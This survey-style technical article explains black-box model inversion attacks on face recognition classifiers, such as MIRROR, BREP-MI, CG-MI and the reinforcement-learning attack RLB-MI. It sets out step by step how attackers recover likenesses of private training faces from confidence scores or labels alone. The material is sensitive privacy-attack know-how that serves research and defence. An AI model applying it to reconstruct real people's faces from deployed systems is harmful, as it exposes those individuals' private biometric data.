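# Sequential search methods for black-box model inversion attacks

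## What is model inversion, and what can an attacker learn from queries alone?

A model inversion attack uses access to a trained machine learning model to recover information about the data it was trained on. The best-studied case is face recognition. A company might train a network on photographs of a thousand people, keeping the photographs private but letting outsiders use the network. The attacker picks one of those people and tries to produce a picture of their face. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveys similar attacks on text models and on graphs such as social networks, but the search methods described here were developed mainly for face recognition.

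The network under attack, the target model, is a classifier: it takes an image and returns one number for each person it can recognise. Each of those people is one class of the model, or one identity. The last layer computes a raw score $a_i$ for every identity $i$, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and together they sum to 1, so users read $p_i$, called the confidence score, as the probability that the image shows person $i$. A clear photo of someone in the training set might get 0.97 for the right person and close to 0 for everyone else. A plain classifier of this kind can't answer "none of these", so a photo of a stranger or a teapot also gets a thousand numbers that sum to 1. This helps an attacker, who can submit any image and always get an answer.

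### A likeness or a photograph

"Recovering the training data" could mean two things. The attacker might obtain a representative image that any acquaintance would recognise as the target person but that matches no particular photo. Or the attacker might obtain a specific photo from the private set. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, call the first "recovery" and the second "reconstruction". Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, made much the same distinction between "training class inference" and "data reconstruction". Most authors use "reconstruct" for both.

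Almost all attacks that search for a face by querying a classifier aim to produce a likeness of the person. In *SoK*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that some researchers don't consider one representative sample per class to be proper data reconstruction, and add that the field has no agreed definition of the term.

The objection is right as a description, but how much it matters depends on what a class is. In *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that diagnoses diseases, where a representative image of a class shows roughly what a textbook would show. In a face recogniser, each class is a person, so the likeness is itself private information. Li, Bai and colleagues also measured how many individual training photos the attacks recover, counting a photo as recovered if it was the closest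 training photo to at least one of the attacker's images. Many photos were never recovered, even under the strongest attack they tried, which had full access to the model.

### From drug doses to pixels

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first model inversion attack. Its target was a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from age, height, medical history and genetic markers. The attacker knew a patient's actual dose and some background facts, and wanted to infer a genetic marker. A marker has only a handful of possible values (three, for one of the two genes involved), so the attacker could run the model on each one without needing to see inside it. The attacker then weighted each candidate by how close the prediction came to the known dose and by how common the values are among patients. The resulting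 guesses were up to 22% more accurate than guesses from population frequencies alone, and only about 5% worse than those of a model built to predict the marker directly.

A photograph has too many possible combinations of pixel values to try them all, so *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) replaced enumeration with optimisation. Its images had about 10,300 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. The attack started with every pixel at zero and computed how changing each one would affect the model's confidence score for the target person. It then adjusted all the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeated this for up to 5,000 steps. The target models were small networks trained to recognise 40 people from seven photos each. Against the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, the attack took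 1.4 seconds on average. Crowd workers who saw the result next to five photographs that included the right person identified that person up to 87% of the time. The attack produced blurrier faces from networks with hidden layers, and workers identified those less accurately.

That attack needed the model's parameters, because the gradient (the list of those per-pixel changes) is computed from them. Fredrikson and colleagues also tried the attack without the parameters. An attacker can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and observing the score, which takes roughly two queries per pixel, or some 20,600 queries for one step. At 70 milliseconds per query, one step takes about 24 minutes. The network with one hidden layer needed about 3,100 steps, or around 64 million queries. They put the time to recover a single face from either of the two larger networks at 50 to 80 days.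 *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a commercial face recognition service at a tenth of a cent or more per call, so those 64 million queries would cost at least 64,000 dollars. The scores contain the information the attacker needs, but each query reveals very little of it.

The pixel method failed on deep networks, even for attackers who had the gradients. In 2020 Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested it on three deep face classifiers in *The Secret Revealer*. They measured attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier trained on the private data assigns to the target identity. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows that this figure depends on the choice of that classifier. The pixel method scored zero on all three target models. The models did classify the finished images as the right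 person, so the optimisation had worked, but the images were meaningless patterns. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A deep network has so many of them that a search that maximises confidence without constraining the image tends to find one long before it finds a face.

Earlier work had tried to guide the search with hand-written rules about what images look like, such as penalties on extreme pixel values or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Yang and colleagues judged these rules too weak for large networks because they do not capture the meaning of an image; many smooth images, for example, do not show faces.

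### Searching a generator's latent space

Zhang and colleagues got around this by restricting the attacker's search to faces. Their attack, GMI (for "generative model inversion"), uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns a vector of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs. The space of all latent vectors is called the latent space. After training on public face photos, the generator produces a plausible face from nearly any latent vector of the kind it saw in training. What it has learned about how faces generally look, which the hand-written rules could not express, is called the image prior.

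With the generator fixed, GMI searches for the latent vector whose image the target model classifies as the target person. It starts from five random vectors, improves each with 1,500 gradient steps, and keeps the one that the target model scores best. A small extra term based on the discriminator's output penalises images that look fake. Attack accuracy on the three deep networks rose from zero to 28%, 44% and 46%. In a control test, faces synthesised from the public data alone looked realistic but scored zero, so the identity in GMI's images came from the target model.

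Nearly every later attack of this type keeps that structure. Stripped to its core, the shared objective is

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z} \; T_y(G(z))$$

Here $z$ is a latent vector and $G$ is the generator, so $G(z)$ is an image. $T$ is the target model, $y$ is the target identity, and $T_y(G(z))$ is the model's confidence score for $y$ on that image. "Arg max" means the $z$ with the highest score. The attacker's final answer is the image $G(z^*)$.

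Papers usually write this in a slightly more elaborate form. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) minimises a loss with one part that rewards high confidence in $y$ and another that keeps the image realistic. If the first part is $-\log T_y(G(z))$ and the realism part has zero weight, minimising the loss is equivalent to the formula above, since taking a logarithm does not change which $z$ scores highest.

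The formula contains no private photographs. The attacker cannot measure how closely a face resembles the target person, so they use the model's confidence instead. This works only if confidence rises as the face gets closer to the real one. Zhang and colleagues tracked both quantities during an attack on an undefended model. As confidence rose, the face's distance to the nearest private photo of the target, measured in the features of a neural network, steadily fell.

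In the common low-resolution set-up, the attacker first draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution, one random number per latent dimension. The generator, running on the attacker's own computer, turns $z$ into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 numbers). The attacker submits the image to the target model and gets back a vector of, say, 1,000 confidence scores. Entry $y$ of that vector is the value of the objective at $z$, and for a random face it will usually be tiny. The attacker then uses all the scores returned so far to choose another $z$. The methods differ mainly in how they make this choice, and one family uses a reinforcement learning agent.

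### Three levels of access

What comes back from the target model decides which methods are open to the attacker. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. Because the attacker always owns the generator, the chain rule then gives an uphill direction in latent space directly:

$$\nabla_z T_y(G(z)) = J_G(z)^{\top} \, \nabla_x T_y(x), \qquad x = G(z)$$

The matrix $J_G(z)$ describes how each pixel responds to each latent coordinate, and anyone with the generator can compute it. The other factor, $\nabla_x T_y(x)$, describes how the score responds to each pixel. Computing it requires access to the target model's internals. A black-box attacker lacks that access and can only submit images and read the outputs. Black-box access is the realistic case for commercial services such as Amazon Rekognition, which do not release their parameters.

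Black-box access can be score-based, where each query returns the full vector of confidence scores, or label-only, where it returns just the name of the top-scoring class. Suppose a toy model recognizes three people and an attacker is targeting the third. The first image gets the scores 0.08, 0.71 and 0.21. The attacker shifts $z$ slightly, and the scores become 0.08, 0.68 and 0.24. A score-based attacker sees the third score rise and knows that the shift helped. A label-only attacker gets "person two" both times and learns nothing about the direction. Even the score-based attacker has learned about only one shift, whereas a gradient would have ranked all possible small shifts at once.

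Papers name these levels differently. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reserves "black-box" for attacks that see confidence scores and treats label-only attacks as a separate category. The benchmark *MIBench* (2024) does the same. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) calls both kinds black-box, as does the survey by Zhou and colleagues. The broader usage is more convenient, since neither kind of attacker has the gradient. But when a paper calls an attack the best "black-box" method, the comparison may leave out label-only attacks.

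### What the attacker starts with

The attacker in these studies has slightly more than query access, because they also know what the target model is for. Han and colleagues point out that the names of the output classes tend to reveal this. Knowing the task, the attacker can collect public images of the same kind and train a generator on them, or download one that somebody else has trained.

The public images must not show anyone in the private set. Otherwise, the generator could have memorised the target's face from the public photos, and a good reconstruction would not be evidence of leakage from the target model. Wen and colleagues describe the attacker's data as coming from a "similar" distribution (human faces in general) rather than the "same" one (photos of the specific person).

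Four face datasets recur throughout this literature. Experimenters usually cut a dataset in two by identity, train the target model on one part, and give the other part to the attacker as public data. Han and colleagues used these splits, with all images cropped to the centre and shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels:

| Dataset | People in total | Private part, for the target model | Public part, for the generator |
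|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10,177 | 1,000 people (30,027 images) | 30,000 images of the other 9,177 people |
| FaceScrub | 530 | 200 people | the other 330 people |
| PubFig83 | 83 | 50 people | the other 33 people |
| FFHQ | – | none | 30,000 images |

FFHQ, a collection of faces from the photo site Flickr, is used only as public data. It represents an attacker whose photos come from a different source than the private ones, which is surely the usual situation outside the laboratory. When the public and private photos come from one dataset, they share its photographic style and cropping, and Li and colleagues argue in *From Head to Tail* that this makes the attack easier than it should be.

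In the original GMI experiments, attack accuracy depended more on how well the public photos matched the target model's training data than on how many there were. *The Secret Revealer* trained the generator on PubFig83 and attacked models trained on CelebA. Accuracy was 21 to 30 percentage points lower than with a generator trained on other people from CelebA. Rotating the public faces so that the eyes were level and cropping out the background reduced the gap to between 7 and 15 points. Using 100 public identities instead of 1,000 lowered accuracy by at most 7 points.

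## How do genetic, boundary-based and gradient-estimating searches work?

Fredrikson and colleagues needed about 20,600 queries per step to estimate a gradient pixel by pixel. Searching a generator's latent space takes fewer, since a typical latent vector has 512 coordinates and nudging each one up and down takes 1,024 queries. Several later attacks use only between 2 and a few dozen queries per step by accepting a rougher estimate of which direction to move. All of them are adaptive, but they differ in how much of the earlier answers they keep.

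### Estimating a direction from a few scores

The attacker can move all the coordinates at once. They pick a random direction, submit one image from slightly ahead along it and one from slightly behind, and compare the two scores. Write $s(z)$ for the confidence score at latent vector $z$, $h$ for a small step, and $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$ for the random directions. The estimate of the gradient is

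$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s(z+h\delta_i)-s(z-h\delta_i)}{2h}\;\delta_i$$

The fraction is the slope of the score along $\delta_i$. A direction that raises the score steeply gets a large weight, while one that lowers it gets a negative weight and so pushes the estimate the opposite way. If the entries of each $\delta_i$ are independent standard normal numbers and $h$ is small, the estimate equals the true gradient on average. Mathematicians call this zeroth-order optimisation because it uses function values but no derivatives.

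Take a latent space with only two coordinates, a starting score of 0.10 and $h = 0.1$. Three directions might give these scores:

| Direction $\delta$ | Score ahead | Score behind | Slope | Slope × $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) |
| (1, −2) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | (0.5, −1.0) |
| (−2, 1) | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.7 | (1.4, −0.7) |

The last column averages to (0.7, −0.5). These scores come from a function whose true gradient is (0.3, −0.1), so the estimate is too long but points only about 17 degrees away from the true gradient. Moving by a tenth of the estimate raises the score from 0.10 to about 0.126.

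In two dimensions this method is inefficient. It took six queries, while nudging the two coordinates separately would have given the exact gradient in four. The method is useful when there are hundreds of coordinates and many rough steps make more progress than a few exact ones. In attacks that look for adversarial examples by changing pixels, estimates of this kind needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel nudging, according to *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

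### BMI-S: changing only the styles that matter

Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *Sparse Black-Box Inversion Attack with Limited Information*, applied this to StyleGAN2, a generator that produces much sharper faces than the early GANs. StyleGAN2's mapping network turns the latent vector $z$ into style vectors $w$, and its synthesis network turns those into an image. Each style vector feeds a different layer of the synthesis network and controls different features. Some features, such as the eyes and nose, matter more to a face recogniser than others, such as the hair. The attack, BMI-S, therefore changes only the four style vectors that contribute most to recognition.

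Each step uses 20 queries. The estimator is a one-sided version of the formula above, so it omits the backward query. It uses a loss instead of a score, so the attacker moves in the opposite direction to the estimated gradient. The attacker then discards the 20 answers and keeps only the updated style vectors.

The targets were two pre-trained face recognisers, set up as companies deploy them. The owner registers some faces, and the system compares each new image with the stored features of those faces, so the attacker recovers a registered face rather than one from the training set. Xu and colleagues allowed 30,000 queries per attack and counted an attack as successful if the similarity to the registered features exceeded 0.75. Across two datasets and two recognisers, BMI-S succeeded in 82% to 88% of cases. The same estimator without the restriction to key styles succeeded in 74% to 81%,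 and coordinate-by-coordinate estimation in 3% to 9%. The low rate for coordinate-by-coordinate estimation was almost inevitable, since it uses 1,024 queries a step and exhausts the budget after 29 steps.

The target model itself computes the similarity, so an adversarial example could also reach 0.75. But Xu and colleagues sent the images to a separate online face comparison service as well. The average scores there were 0.71 to 0.79 for BMI-S and less than 0.05 for the coordinate-wise attack.

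The paper's reported accuracy for gradients estimated from 20 random directions looks too high. The paper measures the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) and divides it by the number of queries. The results are 0.001 for the coordinate-wise estimate and 0.025 for 20 random directions, which correspond to cosine similarities of about 1.0 and 0.5. But 20 random directions cover only a small part of a 512-dimensional space, so the best cosine similarity they can achieve averages about 0.2. The success rates do not depend on this measurement.

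### DarkerBB: searching with similarity scores alone

Systems that verify identities often return a single number, the similarity between the submitted photo and one enrolled person. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents DarkerBB, an attack on such systems that uses one random direction per step. Its image prior is a set of 1,024 "eigenfaces" rather than a neural generator. Eigenfaces are the main patterns of variation that principal component analysis extracts from the FFHQ photos. Any face is roughly the average face plus a weighted sum of eigenfaces, and the attacker searches for the weights $c$.

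The search starts from the average face, with every weight at zero. At each step the attacker draws a random vector $u$, queries the faces with weights $c+u$ and $c-u$, and gets back two similarities, $s_+$ and $s_-$. The update is

$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\, k\, \frac{s_+ - s_-}{2\sigma}\, u$$

where $k = 1{,}024$ is the number of weights, $\sigma = 0.3$ sets the typical size of each entry of $u$, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. If the similarities are 0.31 and 0.27, the weights move along $u$. If they are the other way round, the weights move the same distance backwards. The attacker makes ten trial runs of 500 steps, keeps the one that reached the highest similarity, and continues it for another 15,000 steps. Apart from the best trial run, nothing carries over from one step to the next except the current weights.

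Razzhigaev and colleagues tested their reconstructions on benchmarks made of photo pairs, where a recogniser must decide whether both photos show the same person. They replaced one photo in each matching pair with a reconstruction. When the attack had targeted the recogniser ArcFace, ArcFace's accuracy on the LFW benchmark was 99.78%, against 99.83% with real photos. The accuracy of FaceNet, a recogniser that the attack had not queried, was 92.23%, against 99.18%. On two harder benchmarks, FaceNet's accuracy fell from 91.55% to 82.00% and from 95.74% to 83.23%. Guessing gives about 50%, so the reconstructions clearly preserve identity, but some of the resemblance that ArcFace detects is specific to ArcFace.

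Longer searches make that worse. ArcFace's similarity score was still rising after 45,000 steps, while FaceNet's levelled off at around 20,000 to 25,000 steps and then tended to decline. The attacker has no photo of the target, so they cannot tell when the decline begins.

The trial runs come from an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2021) found in *Darker than Black-Box* that a single run sometimes settled on the wrong person, and that runs heading for the right person improved faster from the start, so a few short runs were enough to pick a good one. In DarkerBB, increasing the number of trial runs from three to ten raised FaceNet's accuracy on LFW from 88.18% to 92.23%, and using fifteen brought no further gain. At each step, the 2021 attack tried a batch of random changes and applied the one with the highest similarity. It did not estimate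 a gradient and made no further use of the other changes' scores.

### MIRROR: breeding latent vectors

A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of candidates instead of a single one. An, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *MIRROR*, used one to search the style vectors $w$ of the original StyleGAN:

1. Draw many random vectors $z$, turn them into style vectors and images, and query the target model with each image. Keep the $n$ vectors with the highest confidence for the target identity.
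2. Copy the best vector unchanged into the next generation.
3. Fill the other places with "children". Pick two parents at random, favouring those with higher confidence, and take each coordinate of the child from one parent or the other. If the parents score 0.6 and 0.2, each coordinate comes from the first with probability 0.75.
4. Mutate the child by adding small random amounts to some of its coordinates.
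5. Clip any coordinate that has left its normal range.
6. Query the new generation and repeat from step 2, until the best confidence passes a chosen threshold or the rounds run out.

Crossover (step 3) assumes that good features are separable, so that one parent's eyes and another's jaw can be combined in one child. This is one reason to breed style vectors rather than the original $z$. An and colleagues found that faces with similar features lie closer together in $w$ than in $z$, where they are scattered across many small regions.

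MIRROR keeps more from past queries than the gradient estimators do. Within a run, it keeps the current population and its scores. It can also reuse the initial pool for different targets, because each answer contains a confidence score for every identity. As Li and colleagues point out, an attacker targeting fifty people needs to query the model on the pool only once. An and colleagues' published code first computes the target model's outputs on the StyleGAN samples and saves them to a file.

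Clipping matters because the synthesis network accepts any $w$, including vectors that the mapping network would never produce. Some of the resulting images look nothing like a face but still get high confidence. When An and colleagues ran a gradient search in $w$ for 20,000 steps without clipping, the faces became badly distorted. Restricting each coordinate of $w$ to a fixed range did not help, because the coordinates have lopsided distributions that a simple range fits poorly.

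The lopsidedness comes from the last operation in the mapping network, a "leaky ReLU", which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Just before that operation, each coordinate follows a bell curve with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which the attacker can measure by sampling on their own computer. MIRROR therefore undoes the operation, limits each coordinate to between $\mu-\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$, and applies the operation again. For example, if $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 1.2, the lower limit is −1.1. Undoing the leaky ReLU turns a coordinate of $w$ at −0.5 into −2.5, so MIRROR raises it to −1.1, and reapplying the leaky ReLU gives −0.22.

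About a third of the coordinates of an ordinary random vector fall outside one standard deviation, so clipping to that limit also pulls every face towards the average. People still preferred the clipped faces. In a comparison using the white-box version of the attack, they chose clipped $w$ over unclipped $w$ 73% of the time, but chose it over an unclipped search in $z$ only 55% of the time.

**Results.** The targets were six face recognition models that other people had trained, on datasets of 2,622 to 10,575 people. An and colleagues attacked 100 identities per model, none of whom appeared in the generator's training photos. One of their measures was the distance between a reconstruction and the average of the target person's photos, in the features of a second model that the attack had not queried. For a ResNet-50 network trained on the VGGFace2 dataset, the average distances were:

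| Method | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Inversion network of Yang and colleagues | 234 |
| Best face in the initial pool | 201 |
| MIRROR, black-box | 172 |
| MIRROR, white-box | 148 |

The second row is a baseline that earlier papers left out. Picking the best of many random faces, with no search afterwards, beat the leading black-box attack of the time. The genetic search then closed a little over half of the remaining gap to the white-box result. An and colleagues also ran the attack on two commercial services.

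Genetic searches work on other kinds of data too. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes one that attacks classifiers of body-movement recordings by evolving artificial activity profiles until they reproduce a user's biometric characteristics.

### CG-MI: learning the shape of the search

CG-MI, the attack in *Breaking the Black-Box* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2024), uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that does not cross parents with each other. CMA-ES maintains a probability distribution over latent vectors, with a centre, an overall size and a shape. In each of 300 rounds, the attack draws 25 vectors from the distribution and queries the target model with their images. It then moves the centre towards the best vectors, stretches the distribution along the directions in which they lay, and adjusts its overall size.

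CMA-ES discards the individual scores after each round, but uses them to update the shape of its search distribution. If vectors that differ in one particular combination of coordinates keep scoring best, later rounds explore that combination more widely. In 512 dimensions, a full description of the shape takes 131,328 numbers, so 7,500 scores can only give a rough estimate of it. Even so, on a model trained on FaceScrub, CMA-ES reached an attack accuracy of 90.92%, against 54.65% for Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the past scores and queries where that model looks promising. Li and colleagues later left the choice of optimiser to an automatic selector called NGOpt.

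CG-MI deals with implausible faces differently from MIRROR. It searches over $z$ and passes every candidate through the mapping network, which Liu and colleagues argue always produces meaningful faces. When they searched the style vectors directly, accuracy on a CelebA model fell from 77.86% to 0.03%. The drop may not be due only to implausible faces, because the direct search also had to set 14 separate style vectors, or 7,168 numbers instead of 512. CMA-ES would struggle with that many even if every point were a plausible face. Liu and colleagues also used truncation, a standard StyleGAN2 setting, to halve the distance between a face's styles and the average in the first eight layers. CG-MI therefore pulls its candidates towards the average face, as MIRROR does.

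The main test used a ResNet-18 target model and a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. On CelebA, CG-MI scored 77.86%, compared with 88.28% for the white-box attack Plug & Play, 38.50% for the label-only attack BREP-MI, and 29.25% for the reinforcement learning attack RLB-MI. On FaceScrub, CG-MI scored 90.92% and Plug & Play 98.32%.

Much of CG-MI's lead over the other two black-box attacks comes from its generator. The other two used DCGAN, an older and simpler type, which Liu and colleagues had extended to produce larger images. When CG-MI used a DCGAN, its accuracy on CelebA fell to 32.80%, below BREP-MI's. With a generator trained on paintings of faces (MetFaces), its accuracy was even lower on CelebA, at 24.42%, but reached 59.16% on FaceScrub.

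CG-MI's best results may require access to more than confidence scores, because they use the Poincaré loss, which the paper defines on the raw scores $a_i$ from before the softmax. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can recover the raw scores up to a constant shared by all identities, and the Poincaré loss depends on that constant. The margin loss is unaffected by the constant because it compares the target identity's score with the highest score among the other identities. It gave 71.50% on CelebA, which is probably the fairer figure for an attacker who sees only confidence scores.

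### BREP-MI: searching with labels alone

Small steps tell a label-only attacker almost nothing. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, took larger steps. Their idea is that the most typical face of a person lies deep inside the region of latent space that the model labels as that person, far from the boundary with anyone else. The attack, BREP-MI, looks for the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the region:

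1. Draw random latent vectors until the model labels one of the images as the target identity. Start there.
2. Pick 32 random points on a sphere around the current vector, with radius $R = 2$ at first, and query the label of each.
3. If some of them get another label, move away from those points. If the new vector itself loses the target label, undo the move and sample again.
4. If all 32 get the target label, save the current vector as the best so far, multiply $R$ by 1.3 and return to step 2.
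5. Stop when 1,000 rounds at one radius have failed to produce a sphere with all 32 labels right.

The direction in step 3 comes from an estimator that resembles the one for scores:

$$\widehat{M}(z,R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n)\, u_n$$

Here $u_n$ is a random direction of length 1, and $N = 32$. The function $\Phi$ equals 0 if the model labels the image at $z + Ru_n$ as the target identity, and −1 otherwise. The new vector is $z + \alpha \widehat{M}(z,R)$, where the step size $\alpha$ is a third of the radius, capped at 3. Suppose there are two latent coordinates and the attacker samples the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If only the first point is not labeled as the target, the estimate is (−0.25, 0), which points directly away from that point.

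Once every sampled point has the target label, all the terms are zero and the estimate gives no direction. Enlarging the sphere makes it reach the boundary again. Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier the expected estimate lines up with the true gradient as $R$ grows. In a deep network the alignment improves only up to a certain radius and then gets worse. The same pattern appeared in an attack on 300 identities from CelebA:

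| Radius reached | Identities that reached it | Attack accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 23.00% |
| 4.39 | 100% | 56.00% |
| 7.43 | 100% | 71.67% |
| 12.55 | 71% | 80.28% |
| 16.31 | 20.33% | 70.49% |
| 21.21 | 1.67% | 60.00% |

The last row covers only five people, so its exact figure is unreliable. But the rise from 23% to over 70% covers all 300 people and supports the idea that vectors far from the boundary give better likenesses. BREP-MI discards the labels after each round and keeps the current vector, the best vector and the radius.

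BREP-MI's overall attack accuracy was 75.67% on CelebA, 66.00% on PubFig83 and 35.68% on FaceScrub. GMI, with full access to the same target models, got 32%, 24% and 19%. Kahla and colleagues attribute this to the fact that GMI can get stuck on a single high-confidence point surrounded by poor ones, whereas BREP-MI tests the surrounding points at every step. The only score-based attack in their comparison, the inversion network of Yang and colleagues, never exceeded 2% in this test. Scores are still at least as useful as labels, since anyone who sees the scores also sees the label and could run BREP-MI.

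### The cost of the first hit

BREP-MI cannot begin its search until the model labels a randomly generated face as the target person. Let $q$ be the share of the generator's faces that get this label. The chance of having no hit after $n$ independent draws is $(1-q)^n$, which never reaches zero, and the average wait is $1/q$ draws. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the average is 1,000 queries, and about 0.7% of attackers would still have no hit after 5,000. The attacker doesn't know $q$, so a long wait could be due to bad luck or to a generator that almost never produces a face with the target label.

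Real models assign labels to generated faces very unevenly. Li and colleagues submitted 20,000 faces from a generator trained on CelebA to a model that recognises 8,631 people, and the model assigned no faces to 65.9% of those people. Doubling the number of faces reduced that share only slightly, because the model assigned most of the new ones to people who already had many. When the faces came from a generator trained on the more varied FFHQ photos, more people were matched to at least one face, but the distribution was still very uneven.

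In the CelebA experiments of *Trap-MID* (2024), BREP-MI needed 553 rounds of sampling to find a starting vector for all 1,000 identities of an unprotected model. Against a model trained with the paper's defense, it had found one for 942 of them after 820,000 rounds. A score-based attacker avoids this wait, because a face that gets a confidence of 0.002 for the target is already a better starting point than one that gets 0.001.

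## How does the search become a sequential decision problem?

In 2023, attacks that had access to confidence scores were not yet using them fully. When Han and colleagues compared existing attacks, MIRROR, which uses the scores, did worse than BREP-MI, which uses only labels. But BREP-MI must first find an image that the model labels as the target class, and the time this takes is unpredictable. Han and colleagues' own attack, RLB-MI, can start from any latent vector and trains a reinforcement learning agent to propose better ones.

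Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. It needs the problem in a standard form called a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. A transition rule produces the next state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A series of steps from a start to a stopping point is an episode. The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

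$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In chess, the state is the position and the action is a move. The reward may come only at the end of the game, so the agent has to learn moves whose benefit comes much later. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

### States, actions and transitions

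In RLB-MI the state $s$ is a latent vector. Each episode starts from a fresh one, drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Han and colleagues rejected the obvious choice of action, a small move from the current vector to a nearby one, as in path-finding programs. They write that such an agent gets stuck in poor spots or fails completely, and they blame the wide variation between states and the small area the agent explores relative to the whole latent space. They give no accuracies for this version, but the geometry makes their explanation plausible. In a latent space with 100 dimensions, a typical random vector has a length of about 10, and two random vectors lie about 14 apart. An agent that takes steps of length 1 needs at least 14 steps to get from one to the other, and it has to learn a different direction for every starting point.

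The action $a$ in RLB-MI is therefore a complete latent vector, which the paper calls a guidance vector. The state moves some of the way towards it:

$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$, the "diversity factor", is the share of the old state that remains. Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, the state is (2, −1) and the action is (0, 1). With $\alpha = 0.75$, the next state is (1.5, −0.5), a quarter of the way from the old state to the action. With $\alpha = 0$, the next state is the action.

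An agent can learn to choose destinations more easily than displacements, because a good destination is good from every starting point. However, in the later attack *PPO-MI* (2025), the agent again proposes modifications to the current vector.

### The reward and its cliff

The attacker computes the reward from the target model's confidence scores, using natural logarithms:

$$r_1 = \ln T_y(G(s')), \qquad r_2 = \ln T_y(G(a))$$

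$$r_3 = \ln \max\{\epsilon,\; T_y(G(s')) - \max_{i \neq y} T_i(G(s'))\}$$

$$R = 2r_1 + 2r_2 + 8r_3$$

The first term rewards a high confidence score for the target identity on the new state's image, and the second does the same for the action's image. The third uses the margin, which is the target identity's score minus the highest score of any other identity. When another identity scores higher than the target, the margin is negative and has no logarithm, so the formula uses $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ instead. No term can exceed 0, and a perfect image would receive a reward of 0.

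Logarithms help at the start of a search, when all the confidence scores are tiny. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 barely changes the raw score, but it adds 9.2 points to $2r_1 + 2r_2$, the same as a rise from 0.1 to 1.

Take an image that gets 0.02 for the target identity and 0.30 for the strongest rival. Assume that the action and the next state are the same vector, as they are in the published experiments. Then $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both $\ln 0.02 = -3.91$, and together they contribute −15.6. The margin is negative, so $r_3 = \ln 10^{-7} = -16.12$, which contributes −128.9. The reward is about −144.6. For an image with 0.60 for the target and 0.10 for the rival, the margin is 0.50 and the reward is only about −7.6. The table adds two cases in between, with all rewards rounded:

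| Target's score | Strongest rival's score | $2r_1 + 2r_2$ | $8r_3$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | −15.6 | −128.9 | −144.6 |
| 0.29 | 0.30 | −5.0 | −128.9 | −133.9 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | −4.7 | −36.8 | −41.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.0 | −5.5 | −7.6 |

Raising the target's score from 0.02 to 0.29 adds about 11 points to the reward, while raising it another 0.02 adds 92, because the target becomes the top class. The reward is continuous there, but it rises so steeply that it is effectively a jump.

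When the target's score is below the rival's, the third term is constant, so the rival's score doesn't affect the reward. An image with 0.02 for the target gets a reward of −144.6 whether the rival has 0.03 or 0.90. Only the first two terms can guide the agent towards images where the target scores higher than the rival. Once it does, the third term dominates, and the agent gains most by widening the margin. Han and colleagues added this term so that the face would have features that set the target apart from other people.

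RLB-MI's reward has no term for whether the image looks real. GMI had one, based on its discriminator, but RLB-MI relies entirely on the generator to make images realistic.

### Soft actor-critic

The agent learns by soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). It trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor takes a state and produces a mean and a spread for each coordinate of the action, and the program draws each coordinate at random from the corresponding bell curve. The critic takes a state and an action and predicts the return.

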